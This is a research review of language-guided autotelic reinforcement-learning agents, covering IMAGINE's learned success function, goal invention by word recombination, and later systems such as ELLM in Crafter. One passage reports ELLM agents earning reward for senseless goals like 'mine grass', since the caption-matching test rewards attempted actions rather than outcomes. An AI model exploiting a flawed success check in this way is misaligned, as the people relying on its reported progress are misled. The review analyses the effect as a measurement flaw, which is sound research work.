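Infants pursue goals before they can state them. Chu and Schulz describe experiments in which eleven-month-olds saw an object apparently pass through a solid wall or float in the air. The infants banged the object that had passed through the wall and dropped the one that had floated, as if testing them. In related work, infants who learned that the wall had a hole no longer explored in this way. Animals provide similar evidence. Dolphins that blow bubbles to trap fish may also blow them when no fish are around, and crows deliberately balance on unstable branches.

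Vygotsky and Piaget, who founded the debate, would not have been surprised that infants and animals can think without language. Vygotsky used Wolfgang Köhler's studies of apes to argue that thought and speech have separate origins, and he accepted that children think before they speak. Piaget held that logical operations have roots deeper than language. Evidence from infants and animals refutes only the claim that all thinking requires language. The remaining question is what language adds. It may be necessary for developing certain abilities, or it may be the medium in which some thinking takes place.

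Language most plausibly extends an existing capacity for setting goals. A sentence makes it easy to specify what must not happen ("without touching the floor"), to refer to things that are absent, and to share a goal with another child. According to Chu and Schulz, the difficulties that animals take on in play stay close to their species' usual ways of moving, while people vary them much more freely. None of these play experiments compared children who could put a goal into words with children who couldn't, so they don't show whether language explains this flexibility.

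### Vygotskian autotelic AI

Colas and colleagues (2022) turn these ideas into a research programme. They argue that most autotelic agents resemble Piaget's child, who learns by acting alone on the physical world. A "Vygotskian" agent would also have partners who describe, explain and advise, and it would learn to produce such language for itself so that it could continue without them. Colas and colleagues identify four kinds of module for this, which respectively describe what the agent has just done, plan, explain and invent goals.

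Experiments with machines already supported some of the proposals. Agents that had learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on the table could then grasp green objects without further training. Learning to generate explanations helped agents with odd-one-out puzzles that required causal and relational reasoning. But these results don't depend on whether Vygotsky was right about children, and they don't confirm that he was.

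Other parts of the programme rest on analogy alone. Colas and colleagues suggest that self-generated language may be "the embryo of an artificial mental life". They also want agents to question the output of language models, as schools teach children to think critically, and to use roadmaps and project-management tools to pursue long-term goals, as organisations do. These may be good ideas, but success with children or organisations is weak evidence that they will work for a neural network trained in a completely different way.

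Even "internalisation" is partly an analogy when applied to artificial agents. Colas and colleagues use the term for agents, including IMAGINE, that learn to generate the kind of description a partner would give. Sigaud and colleagues use a stricter standard and list IMAGINE and DECSTR as lacking internalisation. In children, private speech changes form and gradually comes to guide the task. A network can learn to describe its own behaviour as a partner would without taking over the partner's role in deciding what to try next.

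Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the programme's reliance on cultural knowledge carries a risk. Such knowledge directs a learner to sensible options (knives are in kitchens), but it can also make the learner give up on promising ones too early, as belief in an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of a Sun-centred one. The experiments on play suggest another difficulty, because many of the children kept the goal they were given and changed how they would reach it. A goal-achievement function that checks only whether the agent has the stickers would reward walking straight to the box as much as going round the path backwards.

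## Learning what counts as success from a partner's descriptions

An agent that keeps collecting new goal sentences needs a way to tell whether it has achieved any given one, and engineers can't easily write a test in advance that works for all of them. In IMAGINE, by Colas and colleagues, the agent learns the test from a social partner's descriptions. After each attempt, the partner lists in simple sentences what the agent did, and the agent trains a network to predict which sentences are true of which situations. The agent uses this network as its goal-achievement function and receives no external reward.

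### Playground and the partner

IMAGINE's world, Playground, is a flat square containing a hand and three objects. The objects come from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Each is red, blue or green, and the exact shade and size vary from scene to scene. Animals grow if the hand brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent receives each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise objects by sight. It also receives how much these numbers have changed since the episode began, without which it couldn't distinguish a plant that has grown from one that was always large.

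A small grammar built on the verbs *go*, *grasp* and *grow* produces 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left" and "grasp red cat". The partner is a program that can describe 192 of them. Colas and colleagues held back the other 64 to test how the agent handles new sentences.

The partner also arranges the scene. If the agent picks "grow red cat", the partner adds a red cat and some food or water, then fills the remaining place at random. This helps a lot, because a random scene would contain a red cat only about 3% of the time if every type and colour were equally likely. In their checklist of teaching skills, Sigaud and colleagues credit the partner with a preliminary ability to keep tasks within the learner's reach, but the partner has no model of the learner, so it arranges scenes the same way for a beginner and an expert.

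### Negatives that nobody stated

Suppose an episode ends with the hand holding a red cat in the top left corner. The partner's list includes "grasp red cat", "grasp any cat" and "go top left". The agent stores each of these with the final state as a positive example. A classifier also needs negative examples, but the partner never mentions what the agent failed to do. The agent therefore infers failures from silence. If the partner has used "grow blue cow" in the past and doesn't use it now, the agent stores it as false. Writing D(s) for the partner's descriptions of final state s, and K for all the goals it has ever described, the label is

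r = 1 if g is in D(s), and r = 0 if g is in K but not in D(s).

The agent draws a conclusion from a sentence's absence from the list only if the sentence is in K. "Grasp any animal" isn't in K. It is one of the 64 sentences the partner never uses, so it would be missing from the list even if the hand were holding an animal.

Lair, Colas and colleagues had already used this inference in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (2019), with a simulated arm, two sticks, two objects and 51 possible descriptions. For some goals, it makes up to 95% of the examples negative, so a classifier could be right 95% of the time by labelling every example negative. Lair and colleagues therefore built training sets with at least 20% positives. IMAGINE similarly makes a fifth of each goal's examples positive.

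The inference fails if the partner leaves out true descriptions. If the partner mentions only "grasp red cat", the agent records that holding a red cat does not count as "grasp any cat". Suppose the partner mentions each true sentence with probability q. Then a share 1 − q of the successes get the label 0, and a classifier that fits these labels well will give a success a score of about q. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent learns to reject its own successes if q is below 0.5. Adding extra positives to the training set changes the value of q at which this happens but does not remove the contradictory labels. Omissions in ordinary speech also follow a pattern. Someone who always chooses the most specific description would make "grasp any cat" look false every time.

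A partner who is away for a whole episode does less harm, as long as the agent can tell that the partner is absent rather than present but silent, because the agent can then store no labels for that episode.

### How the network judges a sentence

IMAGINE's goal-achievement function examines the objects one at a time:

R(s, g) = OR( f(x₁ ⊙ α), f(x₂ ⊙ α), f(x₃ ⊙ α) ).

A sentence encoder, a recurrent network, reads the goal word by word and outputs 100 numbers. Another layer turns these into the attention vector α, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The vector xᵢ holds the features of object i and of the hand. The operator ⊙ multiplies α and xᵢ entry by entry, so a value near 0 in α erases a feature and a value near 1 keeps it. The network f then gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the final OR returns 1 if at least one score is above 0.5.

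For example, the goal might be "grasp red cat" in a scene with a red cat, a red cactus and a blue lamp, where the hand is holding the cactus. The network might give the cat 0.35, because it is the right object but the hand isn't holding it, the cactus 0.45, because it is red and in the hand, and the lamp 0.02. No single score exceeds 0.5, so the result is 0, even though the scores for the cat and the cactus add up to 0.80. If the hand then drops the cactus and grasps the cat, the scores for the cat, cactus and lamp might become 0.94, 0.08 and 0.02, and the result is 1.

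All objects share the same f, so whatever it learns about gripping a cat also helps it detect when the hand is gripping a lamp. Colas and colleagues compared this design with a network that reads the whole scene at once, training both on 50,000 recorded attempts. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that are detected. The maximum is 1. The object-by-object network scored 0.98 on sentences from training and 0.64 on the held-back sentences, while the whole-scene network scored 0.60 and 0.22.

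The design also limits which goals the agent can judge. Each score depends on only one object and the hand, so the network cannot check "grasp the cat left of the lamp". An OR also cannot express "grow every plant".

The attention vectors partly show what the network has learned. For "go top" the vector emphasises the hand's vertical position, and for *grow* goals it emphasises the change in an object's size. The pattern is reversed for object types. In the run that Colas and colleagues display, the vector for a sentence about a dog suppresses the dog feature and highlights all the other types, so the highlighted types are the ones the agent is not looking for, and a value near zero indicates a match.

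### Rewards and relabelling without the partner

Once trained, the function supplies the rewards for the policy and helps find true sentences for hindsight relabelling. For each stored step, IMAGINE runs 40 candidate goals through the function and, where possible, replaces the original goal with one that the function accepts, so that about half of the training examples carry a reward. The function only has to recognise a true description, not compose one, so relabelling works even if the partner was away.

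The same function picks the new goal and rewards the agent for reaching it, so if it wrongly accepts a sentence, nothing corrects the mistake until the partner describes a similar situation.

Lair and colleagues measured how much worse an agent performs when it has to learn its own reward function. An agent with the true function reached up to 98% success across the 51 goals. An agent with a learned function did as well on the easier half, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. The learned function's overall precision and recall were almost perfect from the start, which made its quality easy to overestimate. Averaged goal by goal, they took about 80,000 episodes to reach that level. The agent may get stuck on a new goal, because one lucky success gives the function only one positive example, which may not be enough for it to recognise the next success. Still, IMAGINE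 eventually achieved 95% of the described goals in new scenes, averaged over ten runs.

### How much describing IMAGINE needs

By default, IMAGINE's partner attends every episode and reports every true sentence on its list. Colas and colleagues relaxed both conditions, running each variant five times and measuring success on the 64 held-back goals. The agents in these variants could invent goals by recombining sentences. Colas and colleagues compared them with an agent that had the default partner but could not invent goals. In the main experiments, which used ten runs, agents of that kind achieved 51% of the held-back goals, compared with 76% for agents that could invent goals.

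The agents that invented goals did about as well as the baseline when the partner was present in a random 10% of episodes. They did significantly better than the baseline when the partner gave the same amount of feedback in the first 10% of episodes and then left. They roughly matched it when the partner gave one positive and one negative description per episode, or did so in only half the episodes.

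These results are encouraging, but the agents only matched the baseline, so sparser feedback cancelled out roughly what they had gained from inventing goals. Early feedback probably helps through the goal-achievement function, since an agent that can judge its attempts well early on gets better rewards for the rest of training. Early feedback also suits Playground in particular, because the partner arranged the scenes and agents came across all 192 describable goals near the beginning. In an environment where the hard goals turn up late, a partner that left early would never have described them.

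The variant with two descriptions per episode does not test the problem of false negatives, because the partner supplied the negative example and the agent no longer had to infer failure from a missing description. Colas and colleagues did not report what happens when an agent keeps inferring failures from a partner that often omits successes.

### Descriptions, instructions and advice

An agent that fails to follow an instruction, as beginners usually do, learns only that it failed, and the instructor has to know in advance what is possible. A partner who instead waits until after the attempt and describes what happened nearly always has something true to report. Colas and colleagues argue that this is also easier for people and closer to how parents teach language, since parents rarely give an infant a command followed by a reward. But a description can only cover what has already happened,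 so a partner who wants the agent to water a plant has to wait until it does so, though putting the plant and the water within reach may help.

In *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an agent in a room from the video game *Doom* received instructions such as "Go to the green torch". If it walked to the blue torch instead, a program that read the game's internal state supplied "Go to the blue torch" as advice, and the agent relabelled the attempt as a success at that goal. The program also described an object the agent had not reached, after checking that the description didn't fit the one it had reached, and the agent stored a copy of the attempt as a failure to reach that object. The agent therefore didn't have to infer failure from the absence of a description, and it didn't learn a reward function.

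In a large room with seven objects, agents with advice followed 80% of the instructions they had trained on, compared with 8% for agents without it. Agents that got advice only during the first 10% of training followed 75%, and those that got it only during the first 1% followed 73%. On new instructions, the figures were 76% with full advice, 74% with 10% and 66% with 1%. Each figure is an average of only two runs. Colas and colleagues consider their own finding about early feedback consistent with this. However, after the advice stopped, Chan and colleagues' agent still earned a reward from the game for reaching the right object, while IMAGINE had only the reward function it had learned.

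Advice about bad outcomes also helped. In a grid world with six lava tiles, one teacher described only desirable results, while another also described blunders, so that an agent that stepped into lava received "Reach red lava" as a goal it had achieved. After 32 million steps, agents whose teacher described both succeeded 80% of the time and the others 63%, again over two runs. Learning to walk to lava also teaches an agent how to walk. With more lava, more episodes ended without a desirable result, which left the first teacher with nothing to describe, while the second could always describe something.

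### Why a partner should leave things out

In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that a partner should be selective rather than mention as many true sentences as possible. They used ScienceWorld, a text game with simple physics and biology. They confined the agent to a kitchen, where it had about 800 valid actions at each step, and concentrated on 14 goals that lead up to boiling and freezing water. Each goal was a fragment of the game's room description, such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieved it if the fragment appeared word for word in the current description. The reward was therefore a text search, not a learned function. The "hard" goals were those that require getting some water first.

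| Version | Score on all 14 goals | Score on hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Partner names only the 14 goals | 72 ± 17 | 51 ± 48 |
| Partner names everything true | 0 | 0 |
| No descriptions | 4 ± 3 | 0 |
| 14 goals named, common goals dominate replay | 50 ± 9 | 17 ± 36 |
| 14 goals named, 100 nonsense goals added to the agent's targets | 68 ± 16 | 42 ± 45 |

The scores are averages over ten runs, reported with standard deviations. Results vary so much between runs because an agent that happens to find an easy goal early can start sooner on everything that builds on it.

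The talkative partner failed because almost every action makes some new sentence true, including many about containers inside other containers. The agent accumulated around 50,000 goals. If it draws practice goals uniformly from such a list, one of the 14 scored goals comes up about once in 3,600 draws. Teodorescu and colleagues stopped these runs halfway and scored only those 14 goals, so the agents may have learned a lot about containers. The agent that received no descriptions did nearly as badly. In 800,000 steps, an agent acting at random obtained water 473 times but never achieved a hard goal. The version without descriptions also used a simpler memory, so the lack of feedback may not be the only reason it did worse.

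IMAGINE's exhaustive partner and the selective partner in ScienceWorld work in similar ways. Each has a short list of outcomes that researchers thought worth naming, and reports every one the agent achieves. The short list keeps practice focused. IMAGINE also needs the reporting to be complete, because it infers that the agent did not achieve outcomes the partner leaves out.

Even with a short list of goals, an agent that replays stored steps at random will mostly practice opening the freezer rather than rare goals, because it has opened the freezer thousands of times. A better agent first picks a goal and then replays a stored attempt relevant to it, so a goal achieved twice gets as much practice as one achieved two thousand times. Letting common goals dominate cut the score on hard goals from 51 to 17. IMAGINE similarly includes every known goal in every batch when it trains its goal-achievement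 function.

The nonsense goals test well how much the descriptions contribute. Each consisted of "a substance called" followed by a made-up word, so 100 of the 114 targets were impossible, but the score was not significantly lower. The agent acted in pursuit of each target, and the partner's description turned those actions into practice for a real goal. Choosing targets well still helped. Agents that explored further after each attempt scored 78, and those that also favoured goals they achieved about half the time scored 87.

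### People as partners

The partners in all these experiments were programs. They drew on fixed lists or small grammars, read the state of the simulation directly and never made a false statement. Colas and colleagues left unreliable descriptions to future work. Lair and colleagues suggest that a person could replace the program, but people, unlike the programs, are likely to use an open vocabulary and mention only some of what they see. The open vocabulary could make the list of goals grow, as it did with the talkative partner, and the omissions would make some of the inferred negatives wrong.

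People also word things differently. Chan and colleagues tested a mild version of this by replacing one word in each instruction with a synonym the agent had not trained on, such as "lantern" for "torch". With a pretrained sentence encoder, the success rate fell from 80% to 66%. Later systems use pretrained language models to write the descriptions, which widens the vocabulary without involving a person.

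*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) used crowd workers to describe a few thousand recorded robot episodes in their own words. A network then learned to judge from an episode's first and last images whether the robot had done what a sentence says. To create negative examples, the method pairs some episodes with a sentence describing a different episode and swaps the two images in others, so that an opening drawer appears to close. Neither kind of negative example depends on what the workers left out of their descriptions.

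Both tricks can produce false negatives of their own. A sentence borrowed from another episode may also fit this one, and "move the mug" stays true when the images are swapped. The workers were also describing recordings, so their words didn't influence what the robot tried next. In IMAGINE, by contrast, the agent can pursue a new description as a goal in its next episode.

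## Inventing new goals by recombining known sentences

An agent that takes all its goals from a partner's descriptions of what it has done only pursues things it has already achieved at least once. IMAGINE creates new goals by swapping words between goals it already knows, then practises them. Colas and colleagues based the method on construction grammar, which describes language in terms of sentence patterns with slots for different words.

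### The substitution rule

Suppose the partner has described four outcomes, in this order: "grasp red lamp", "grow red lion", "grasp red lion" and "grasp green tree". The agent then does the following.

1. It goes through the list and keeps a sentence as a template if it differs by at least two words from every template so far. Here it keeps all but "grasp red lion".
2. If a sentence differs from a template by exactly one word, the agent treats the two differing words as equivalent. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make *grasp* and *grow* equivalent. "Grasp red lion" and "grasp red lamp" do the same for *lion* and *lamp*. If one of the words already has equivalents, the other joins them.
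3. It replaces one word in a template with an equivalent and keeps the result if it isn't a known goal. "Grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree".

"Grow green tree" is achievable and is one of the 64 held-out goals that the partner never mentions. But the same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which is impossible because furniture never grows. The rule compares only words, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

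Recombination also produces some sentences that make no sense. Because "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" differ only in one word, the method treats *any* and *red* as equivalent, so it can turn "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing". Once imagination is switched on, the agent picks its next goal from the known and imagined goals with equal probability, without filtering out the nonsensical ones.

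### Coverage and precision

Colas and colleagues describe a method of imagining goals by two numbers. Let I be the set of imagined goals, H the 64 held-out goals and A the set of achievable goals. Then

coverage = |I ∩ H| / |H| and precision = |I ∩ A| / |I|.

Coverage is the share of held-out goals that the agent imagines, and precision is the share of imagined goals that it could achieve. When the agent knows all 192 goals the partner can describe, the rule yields 136 new sentences, 56 of which are held-out goals, so coverage is 87.5%. The eight missing goals all contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses. The paper gives the precision as 45%, though 56 out of 136 is 41%. Most of the other sentences are about growing furniture, food or water, or going to places such as "center top". One of them is "go right top", which a person would probably take to mean the top right corner.

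Coverage is high partly because of how the researchers chose the held-out goals. All except the flower goals are new combinations of familiar words, which is what the rule produces. Coverage could be much lower in a world where new outcomes need new words.

### How agents learned to water plants

Practising an imagined goal helps only if the agent can tell when it has succeeded. The partner never says "grow green tree", so the agent has no labelled examples of that goal. Its goal-achievement function has to generalise from sentences about growing animals and grasping trees.

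Animals grow with either food or water but plants only with water, and the partner never describes a plant growing. When Colas and colleagues tested agents on growing plants before the agents began imagining goals, the agents brought food and water about equally often. This is a sensible guess from experience with animals, but it can't work more than about half the time.

After the agents began practising imagined goals, they gradually brought plants more water. Their goal-achievement function had learned from animals that *grow* means an increase in size, and it applied this to plants. Food left a plant the same size, so the agents received a reward only when they brought water. Colas and colleagues call this change behavioural adaptation. The partner never told the agents that plants need water or that they had succeeded in growing one.

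The method works here because growth looks the same in a lion and a tree, and only what the agent must do to cause it differs. If growth looked different in plants, the goal-achievement function could reward the wrong behaviour, and the partner's descriptions would never correct the error.

Imagining goals raised average success on the held-out goals from 51% to 76%. Of the 64 goals, 44 involve growing plants or "living things", eight involve flowers, and the other 12 are combinations such as "grasp any animal". Without imagination, the agents already did very well on those 12, managed about half of the plant goals and failed on flowers. An agent that scored 100%, 50% and 0% on the three groups would average 53%, close to the actual 51%. Most of the rise to 76% must therefore come from learning to water plants, a single discovery that counts towards 44 goals.

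### Which imagined goals help

Colas and colleagues compared the substitution rule with four alternatives that imagined goals at the same rate, running each version ten times.

| Goals the agent imagines | Coverage | Precision | Success on held-out goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals from the substitution rule | 87.5% | 45% | Higher |
| A random half of those goals | 44% | 45% | Higher |
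| The rule's goals plus extra random word sequences | 87.5% | Lower | No significant difference |
| Only achievable goals, including those about flowers (the "oracle") | 100% | 100% | Higher |
| Random word sequences only | Near 0 | Near 0 | No significant difference |

The rule did about as well as the oracle, even though more than half of its goals were impossible. Losing half of the goals did little harm. Agents did about as well on plant goals they had not imagined as on those they had. Practicing "grow green tree" probably also helps with "grow red cactus", so an agent doesn't need to imagine every goal if it imagines some of each kind.

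Lower precision did more damage, since adding more nonsense removed the measurable benefit. The control version, which used only random words, failed. This suggests that the benefit comes from what the imagined sentences mean and not simply from training the network on extra sentences.

To measure exploration, the researchers counted interactions that a person might take to be deliberate, such as carrying water to a plant, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. Imagining goals with the rule increased the number of held-out interactions but barely changed the number of interactions that the partner describes. The low-precision version also increased the number of held-out interactions, but it did not significantly improve the success rate on held-out goals.

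The researchers also counted attempts to give food or water to furniture and to other supplies. Agents do this when they pursue goals such as "grow red lamp", but it can't achieve anything in Playground. Colas and colleagues compare it to a child trying to feed a doll. The oracle, which imagined no impossible goals, showed no increase in these attempts. Trying this once is reasonable, but a high count may just mean that the agent keeps repeating a mistake.

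Agents that imagined only half of the goals the rule could produce explored the held-out interactions more than agents that imagined all of them. Colas and colleagues suggest that these agents mastered each goal better because they had fewer to practise. The researchers see this as a reason to choose imagined goals by learning progress.

### The policy has to generalise too

In the main version of IMAGINE, the policy processes the scene object by object, as the goal-achievement function does, so what the agent learns about carrying water to a lion also applies to carrying it to a tree. Colas and colleagues compared this policy with a "flat" one that processes the whole scene at once. Both versions used the object-by-object goal-achievement function.

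| Policy | Held-out goals, with imagination | Held-out goals, without imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Object-by-object | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Flat | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Imagination helped only the object-by-object policy. Both versions used the same design for the goal-achievement function, so the difference comes from the policy. To benefit from good imagined goals and a way to judge them, an agent also needs a policy that can turn the resulting rewards into new behaviour.

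However, the flat policy did poorly even on the goals that the partner described, achieving only 40% of them, compared with 95% for the other policy. Its agents may have failed to benefit from imagination because they hadn't learned the basic skills, such as fetching water, that the imagined goals build on. Their goal-achievement function probably also had fewer useful examples to learn from, because those examples come from situations that the policy reaches. A fairer test would use a flat policy that had mastered the described goals.

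### Limits of recombination

The rule can only use known words and known sentence patterns. It will never produce "grow the tree and then go left" if every known goal describes a single outcome. Sigaud and colleagues list hierarchical learning, in which an agent builds complex skills from simpler ones, among the abilities that IMAGINE lacks.

Other ways of combining goals would remove some of these limits. In their survey, Colas and colleagues suggest joining known goals with "and", "or" and "not". If each sentence corresponds to a finite set of arrangements, as in DECSTR, "and" is the intersection of two sets and "or" is their union. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) proposes chaining goals, so that after reaching one goal, an agent imagines another to pursue from there. Neither approach adds new words, but a pretrained language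 model can. LMA3, the agent in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), uses one to write its goals.

Recombination also works best if objects have the same kinds of attributes, as they do in Playground. Colas and colleagues deliberately built this regularity into the networks, and Playground's small grammar is also regular. In ordinary English, though, recombination would treat *boil* and *drink* as equivalent because both "boil the water" and "drink the water" are valid, and it would then turn "boil the egg" into "drink the egg".

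Colas and colleagues nevertheless believe that the rule could scale to more realistic language. They argue that it works in Playground despite a precision of only 45%, and that similar substitutions have helped create extra training data for language-processing systems. But a bad training sentence does such a system little harm, while an agent can waste a whole episode on a bad goal. Their low-precision experiment also suggests that the benefit disappears when too many of the invented goals are nonsense, and a larger vocabulary would probably produce more nonsense.

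They propose two ways to filter imagined goals but leave both to future work. The agent could favour goals on which it is making progress. It could also train several goal-achievement functions and drop the goals they disagree about. The functions are likely to disagree about nonsensical goals, whose meaning doesn't follow from known ones.

### Later tests

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) tested the first kind of filter in Little-Zoo, a text game built on Playground. Combining every instruction with every possible scene gives about 20 million goals, and 80% of the goals used in the experiments were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water. An agent that chose goals by their estimated learning progress still reached at least 90% success in every category of achievable goal, while one that chose at random didn't. Low precision therefore need not prevent learning if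 the agent selects its goals well. But the researchers listed the goals beforehand, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could imagine them itself.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) suggests that agents learn to recombine words more easily when their vocabulary is larger. Simulated robots were trained on a third of the possible commands of the form "push left red pillar", using a low-resolution camera and touch sensors instead of a prepared list of attributes. With six verbs, six colours and five shapes, they succeeded at 85% of the commands they hadn't trained on. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, they succeeded at 29%, although they did equally well on the trained commands. However, the larger vocabulary came with 60 training commands and the smaller with 16, so the number of examples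 may explain some of the difference.

Early in training, the robots succeeded mainly at commands they had practised, and generalised to new ones only later. An agent that imagines goals too early may therefore be unable to interpret them. The robots also struggled with irregular commands. When Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, nine of ten robots first improved on them, then got worse as they applied the general pattern, and finally recovered. Their final success rate on the two commands averaged 51%. These robots had a tutor who rewarded the correct response, whereas an agent practising an imagined goal must rely on its own judgement to detect an exception.

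*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) tested new goals in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Its agent uses a pretrained language model to choose among skills that a smaller network has mastered. After learning "collect wood", the agent succeeded at "collect 4 woods" 91% of the time, compared with between 7% and 55% for three other methods. After training on making a wooden pickaxe, which it did 47% of the time, it made a wooden sword 40% of the time. Replacing "pickaxe" with "sword" is the kind of one-word substitution that IMAGINE would make. The agent's advantage was less clear on the sword, because results varied widely between runs and one of the other methods made it 33% of the time. In these experiments and those with the robots, researchers gave the agents their goals.

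Some recent work tries to rule out bad proposals with logic. *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) reports that agents built on language models often fail when they have to combine familiar elements in new ways. In its design, a language model proposes subgoals and a neural theorem prover checks them for logical consistency. Such a check could reject "grow red lamp", but only if the agent already had the rule that lamps don't grow.

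Davidson and colleagues ran the most direct later test of recombination as a source of goals, using games written as programs. Their search makes new games partly by crossover, which swaps pieces between existing programs. Removing crossover substantially reduced performance, and a version that sampled games directly from the grammar of the programming language did much worse. Recombination therefore seems to help in a richer language than Playground's, at least when a learned score weeds out bad combinations. But no agent trained on these games, so the study doesn't test whether practising recombined goals leads to new skills.

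## Language models that suggest goals and score whether they were reached

IMAGINE relied on a partner for the words in its goals and for the descriptions from which it learned to recognise success. In 2023, two systems used pretrained language models for these purposes instead. A model trained on a large body of text can propose "chop tree" or "drink water" before the agent has done either, and it is less likely than a word-swapping rule to propose an impossible goal such as growing a lamp. But these models worked only with text, so the agent's situation had to be described in words.

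### How ELLM turns suggestions into reward

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, short for "Exploring with LLMs". Agents that seek novelty can spend all their time on outcomes nobody cares about, such as every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. ELLM was meant to avoid this by using goals that are varied, make sense to people and are feasible in the agent's current situation.

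Du and colleagues tested their method mainly in the survival game Crafter. In the original game, a single action, "do", makes the agent attack when it faces a zombie and eat when it faces a plant. They replaced "do" with verb-noun combinations, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. Many of these, such as "drink furnace", are pointless, so knowing what people normally do with things is an advantage.

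At each step, a program reads the game's internal state and writes a caption that lists what the agent sees, what it is facing and what it is carrying. Codex, a language model from OpenAI, receives the caption with a list of verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?", and returns a list of goals. The agent drops any goal it has already achieved in the current episode. It then acts, and a second program describes the action in a few words, such as "attack cow".

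A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns this description c and each of the k suggested goals into vectors, E(c) and E(gᵢ). The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The agent's reward is

r = maxᵢ sim(c, gᵢ) if this maximum exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

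In this example, the numbers are invented and the threshold T is 0.5. The agent is facing a cow, and the model suggests "drink water", "attack cow" and "chop grass". The agent has already drunk water in this episode, so two goals remain. When it hits the cow, the caption is "you hit the cow", which has a similarity of 0.74 to "attack cow" and 0.18 to "chop grass". Because 0.74 is above T, the agent gets a reward of 0.74. Hitting the cow again brings no reward, because "attack cow" is no longer on the list. Without the rule that removes goals already reached in the episode, agents in both of the paper's test worlds learned to repeat a few easy goals.

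The agent can learn from the suggested goals without seeing them. Du and colleagues found no significant advantage during pretraining from giving the policy the goals as input, perhaps because an agent can often guess from the scene what will earn a reward. But an agent trained without that input can't follow a new goal given in words.

### What the Crafter agents learned

Du and colleagues measured exploration by counting how many of the game's built-in achievements an agent unlocked per episode. ELLM averaged about 6 over five runs. An "oracle" agent, which received only sensible and feasible goals and had an exact test of success, averaged 9. Three methods based on novelty stayed below 3.

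One of those three rewarded the agent for every verb-noun combination it had not yet performed in the episode, including "drink tree". This method had an exact test of success and the same rule against repetition as ELLM, so the gap between the two comes mainly from the language model's choice of goals.

The prompt gave the model some help with that choice. Its two worked examples listed seven actions, including six of the ten different sensible goals that earned ELLM agents rewards. Du and colleagues then tried a prompt with only two example goals but much longer instructions. The share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, but the agents explored about as well as before. So the agents probably didn't need the original examples or a high share of good suggestions to explore that well.

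The researchers sorted the original prompt's suggestions, and the goals that actually earned rewards, into four groups.

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable, such as "chop tree" | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as "drink water" with no water in view | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Lacking common sense, such as "mine grass" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
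| Not possible in the game, such as "build a house" | 5.0% | 0% |

Goals that lacked common sense made up 16% of the suggestions but almost a third of the rewarded goals. This is partly because an agent can't achieve an impossible goal and can rarely achieve one that doesn't fit the situation, so few of these earned rewards. But removing them all from the suggestions would raise the share of senseless goals only to 20%. Relative to how often the model suggested them, senseless goals earned rewards about twice as often as sensible ones.

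The likely reason is that the test of success depends on what the agent tried to do, not on what happened. The second caption is the name of the action, and an action counts as successful if the agent performs it in front of the right object. To achieve "mine grass", the agent stands in front of grass and selects "mine grass". Nothing useful happens, but the caption matches the goal word for word. Du and colleagues note that an agent can similarly earn a reward for mining stone without a pickaxe. Sensible goals may take longer because the agent often has to find a particular creature or material first.

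ELLM still explored well, probably because the agent could collect each of these rewards only once per episode. After mining the grass, it had to do something else to earn more reward.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained agents could help with seven specific tasks, such as making a wooden sword or planting two saplings in a row. Training them further on a task worked badly because they often unlearned even basic skills like walking up to objects. Training a new agent and letting the pretrained one choose half of its exploratory actions worked better. Only ELLM had some success on every task, though results varied widely between tasks and runs.

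### When the captions or the suggestions are wrong

In most of these experiments, the game supplied perfect captions. Du and colleagues also trained a network to describe each action, using 847 descriptions from people and 900 synthetic ones. People write sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood", which resemble the short goals less closely than the game's captions do, so they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

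With this captioner, the similarity test missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed every instance of "chop grass", because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) instead of the action. False positives were a bigger problem. For example, chopping a tree usually earned the reward for "chop grass" as well. Such mistakes were common when two achievements shared a word like "wood", "stone" or "collect".

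ELLM unlocked fewer achievements with the learned captioner but still did fairly well over three runs. This is a limited test of robustness because the system used the captioner only for actions that had succeeded. A robot in a real kitchen would also need to recognise failed actions.

The language model's own knowledge mattered more in Housekeep, a simulated home where a robot has to put away misplaced objects. Each of the four tasks had one room and five objects. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place, and ELLM's goals were the placements that got a yes.

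| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct places the model approved | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Wrong places the model rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

Each object has only a few correct places, so rejecting one is a serious error. Some of the model's errors are debatable, such as approving a vase on the living-room table. The official answers came from a survey of people's opinions, and people disagree about where things go. ELLM did better than the novelty methods during pretraining on three of the four tasks, with by far the largest lead on the first two.

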